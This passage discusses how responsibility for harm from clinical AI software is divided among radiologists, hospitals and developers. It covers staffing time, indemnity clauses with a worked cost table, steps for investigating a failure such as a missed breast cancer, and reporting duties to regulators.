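Radiologists are responsible for the mammograms referred to them, under the ordinary standard of care. They should be held responsible for overlooking an obvious tumour even if the software gave it a middling score, but not for missing one that was visible only by comparison with an earlier scan the hospital's system failed to load.

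A manager can easily budget too little time for review. Before the scheme, two radiologists read all 10,000 mammograms, which made 20,000 readings. At 50 an hour, these took 400 hours, or an average of 72 seconds each. The scheme leaves 6,000 readings, so a manager might budget 120 hours. But if the referred mammograms had always taken two minutes per reading, and the easy ones about 51 seconds, the remaining work needs 200 hours. With only 120, the radiologists have 40% less time for each difficult case than before.

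If a radiologist then misses a cancer, the hospital should answer for the shortage. Courts have long recognised that a hospital can be at fault for how it organises care. In the English case *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, the hospital was liable for a delayed delivery because its system did not get a suitably qualified doctor to the mother in time. Doctors still have to do what they can. A radiologist who cannot read a queue safely should report this in writing and stop or slow down, and the hospital should make clear that it will not penalise anyone for doing so.

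Decisions that depend on values need a different division of responsibility. If an intensive care unit uses software to predict recovery, the developer should be responsible for stating exactly which outcome the software predicts, such as survival or independent living. The hospital is responsible for the value judgement in any cut-off that limits treatment. The doctor is responsible for finding out what the patient would have wanted and explaining the forecast honestly. A family that chooses to stop treatment after an honest explanation should not carry the blame if the forecast was wrong.

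### Contracts and indemnity

A contract can undo this allocation. Software vendors may ask hospitals to accept an indemnity clause, which obliges the hospital to cover the vendor's losses from all claims that arise from clinical use. Or vendors may limit their own payments to the fees the hospital has paid.

Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million in damages and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer and 40% to the hospital. Suppose too that the patient can collect the full sum from either. The table shows who bears the cost under three contracts.

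| Contract | Hospital bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| The hospital covers every claim from clinical use | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The hospital can recover at most one year's fees of $150,000 | $1,850,000 | $150,000 |

Under the second contract, a developer that caused most of the harm pays nothing. The third looks more balanced but shifts almost as much of the cost. These clauses do not reduce what the patient receives as long as the hospital can pay, but they weaken the developer's incentive to fix its software. The hospital's own insurance may also exclude liabilities it took on only by contract.

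A hospital should ask for a clause that makes each party pay for the harm it caused and sets any cap on the developer's payments no lower than the developer's insurance cover. It should also make sure that doctors do not personally agree to indemnify the vendor when they click to accept terms of use. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a good argument for a law like the one the AMA wants, or for buying software jointly with other hospitals.

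So that failures can be traced, the contract should also require the developer to report known weaknesses, announce updates before installing them, keep old versions available and help with investigations. It should not prevent the hospital from telling patients, regulators or other hospitals about a fault.

### Investigating a failure

After an injury, people tend to look for the person who made the last decision. *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (Health Tech World, 2025) describes a report, with Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh as first author, that warned of unclear accountability when AI harms patients and limited testing of whether the tools work. An investigation therefore has to examine the software and its setting as well as the clinician.

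Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, at which clinicians review deaths and complications to learn how to prevent them. They can use the same forum for software failures if they invite people who understand the software, the computer systems and the contract. The review should follow the case from the beginning:

1. Preserve the original images, the score, the software version, the cut-off and the access logs before an update overwrites them.
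2. Establish whether the right data reached the software and whether its result reached the right queue.
3. Establish what the clinician saw, when they saw it and how long they had.
4. Run the case again on the same version, and then with any suspected fault corrected.
5. Ask clinicians who do not know the outcome to judge the case.
6. Search for other patients whom the same fault may have affected.

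In a hypothetical case, the software clears a woman who learns 14 months later that she has breast cancer. The hospital runs her original mammogram through the software again and gets the same low score. An engineer then finds that an update to the mammography machine had changed the contrast of its images. With the contrast corrected, her score falls within the referral range. The software had worked as designed, but its developer had not tested it on images like hers.

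The reviewers still need to know whether a radiologist would have found the cancer. They mix her mammogram with 49 others and give them to ten radiologists, which reduces the effect of hindsight. If two of the ten would recall her, the chance that at least one of two independent readers would have recalled her is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If eight would, the chance is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Ten readers give only a rough estimate, and real readers tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, in the first case the woman would probably have received the same all-clear before the scheme began. In the second, the scheme very probably delayed her diagnosis, and the hospital should consider compensating her without waiting for a lawsuit.

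Responsibility for the fault depends on who knew about the update. If the machine's supplier announced the update and the hospital did not check the software afterwards, the hospital is responsible. If the software's developer had learned of the same problem elsewhere and told nobody, the developer is responsible too. The radiologists, who never saw the mammogram, are not responsible.

The most urgent step is to find other patients whose cancers the software may have missed, before those cancers grow. Suppose the software has cleared 1,400 women since the update. The hospital can rerun all their mammograms with the contrast corrected and have radiologists read those that now fall within the referral range.

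Manufacturers and hospitals must also report some failures to regulators. Under the EU's medical device rules, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. In the United States, hospitals have 10 working days to tell the manufacturer about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and must also report deaths to the FDA. These rules may not cover a missed cancer that falls within the software's stated error rate, so hospitals should pool their audit results to find patterns that no single case would reveal.

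Staff speak more freely if the review is confidential, and many American states protect such discussions from use in court. That protection may not extend to a developer's employees who attend, so the hospital should take legal advice before inviting them. Even when the review is confidential, the hospital should tell the patient that software cleared her mammogram, what went wrong and what it has done in response, whether or not anyone was at fault.
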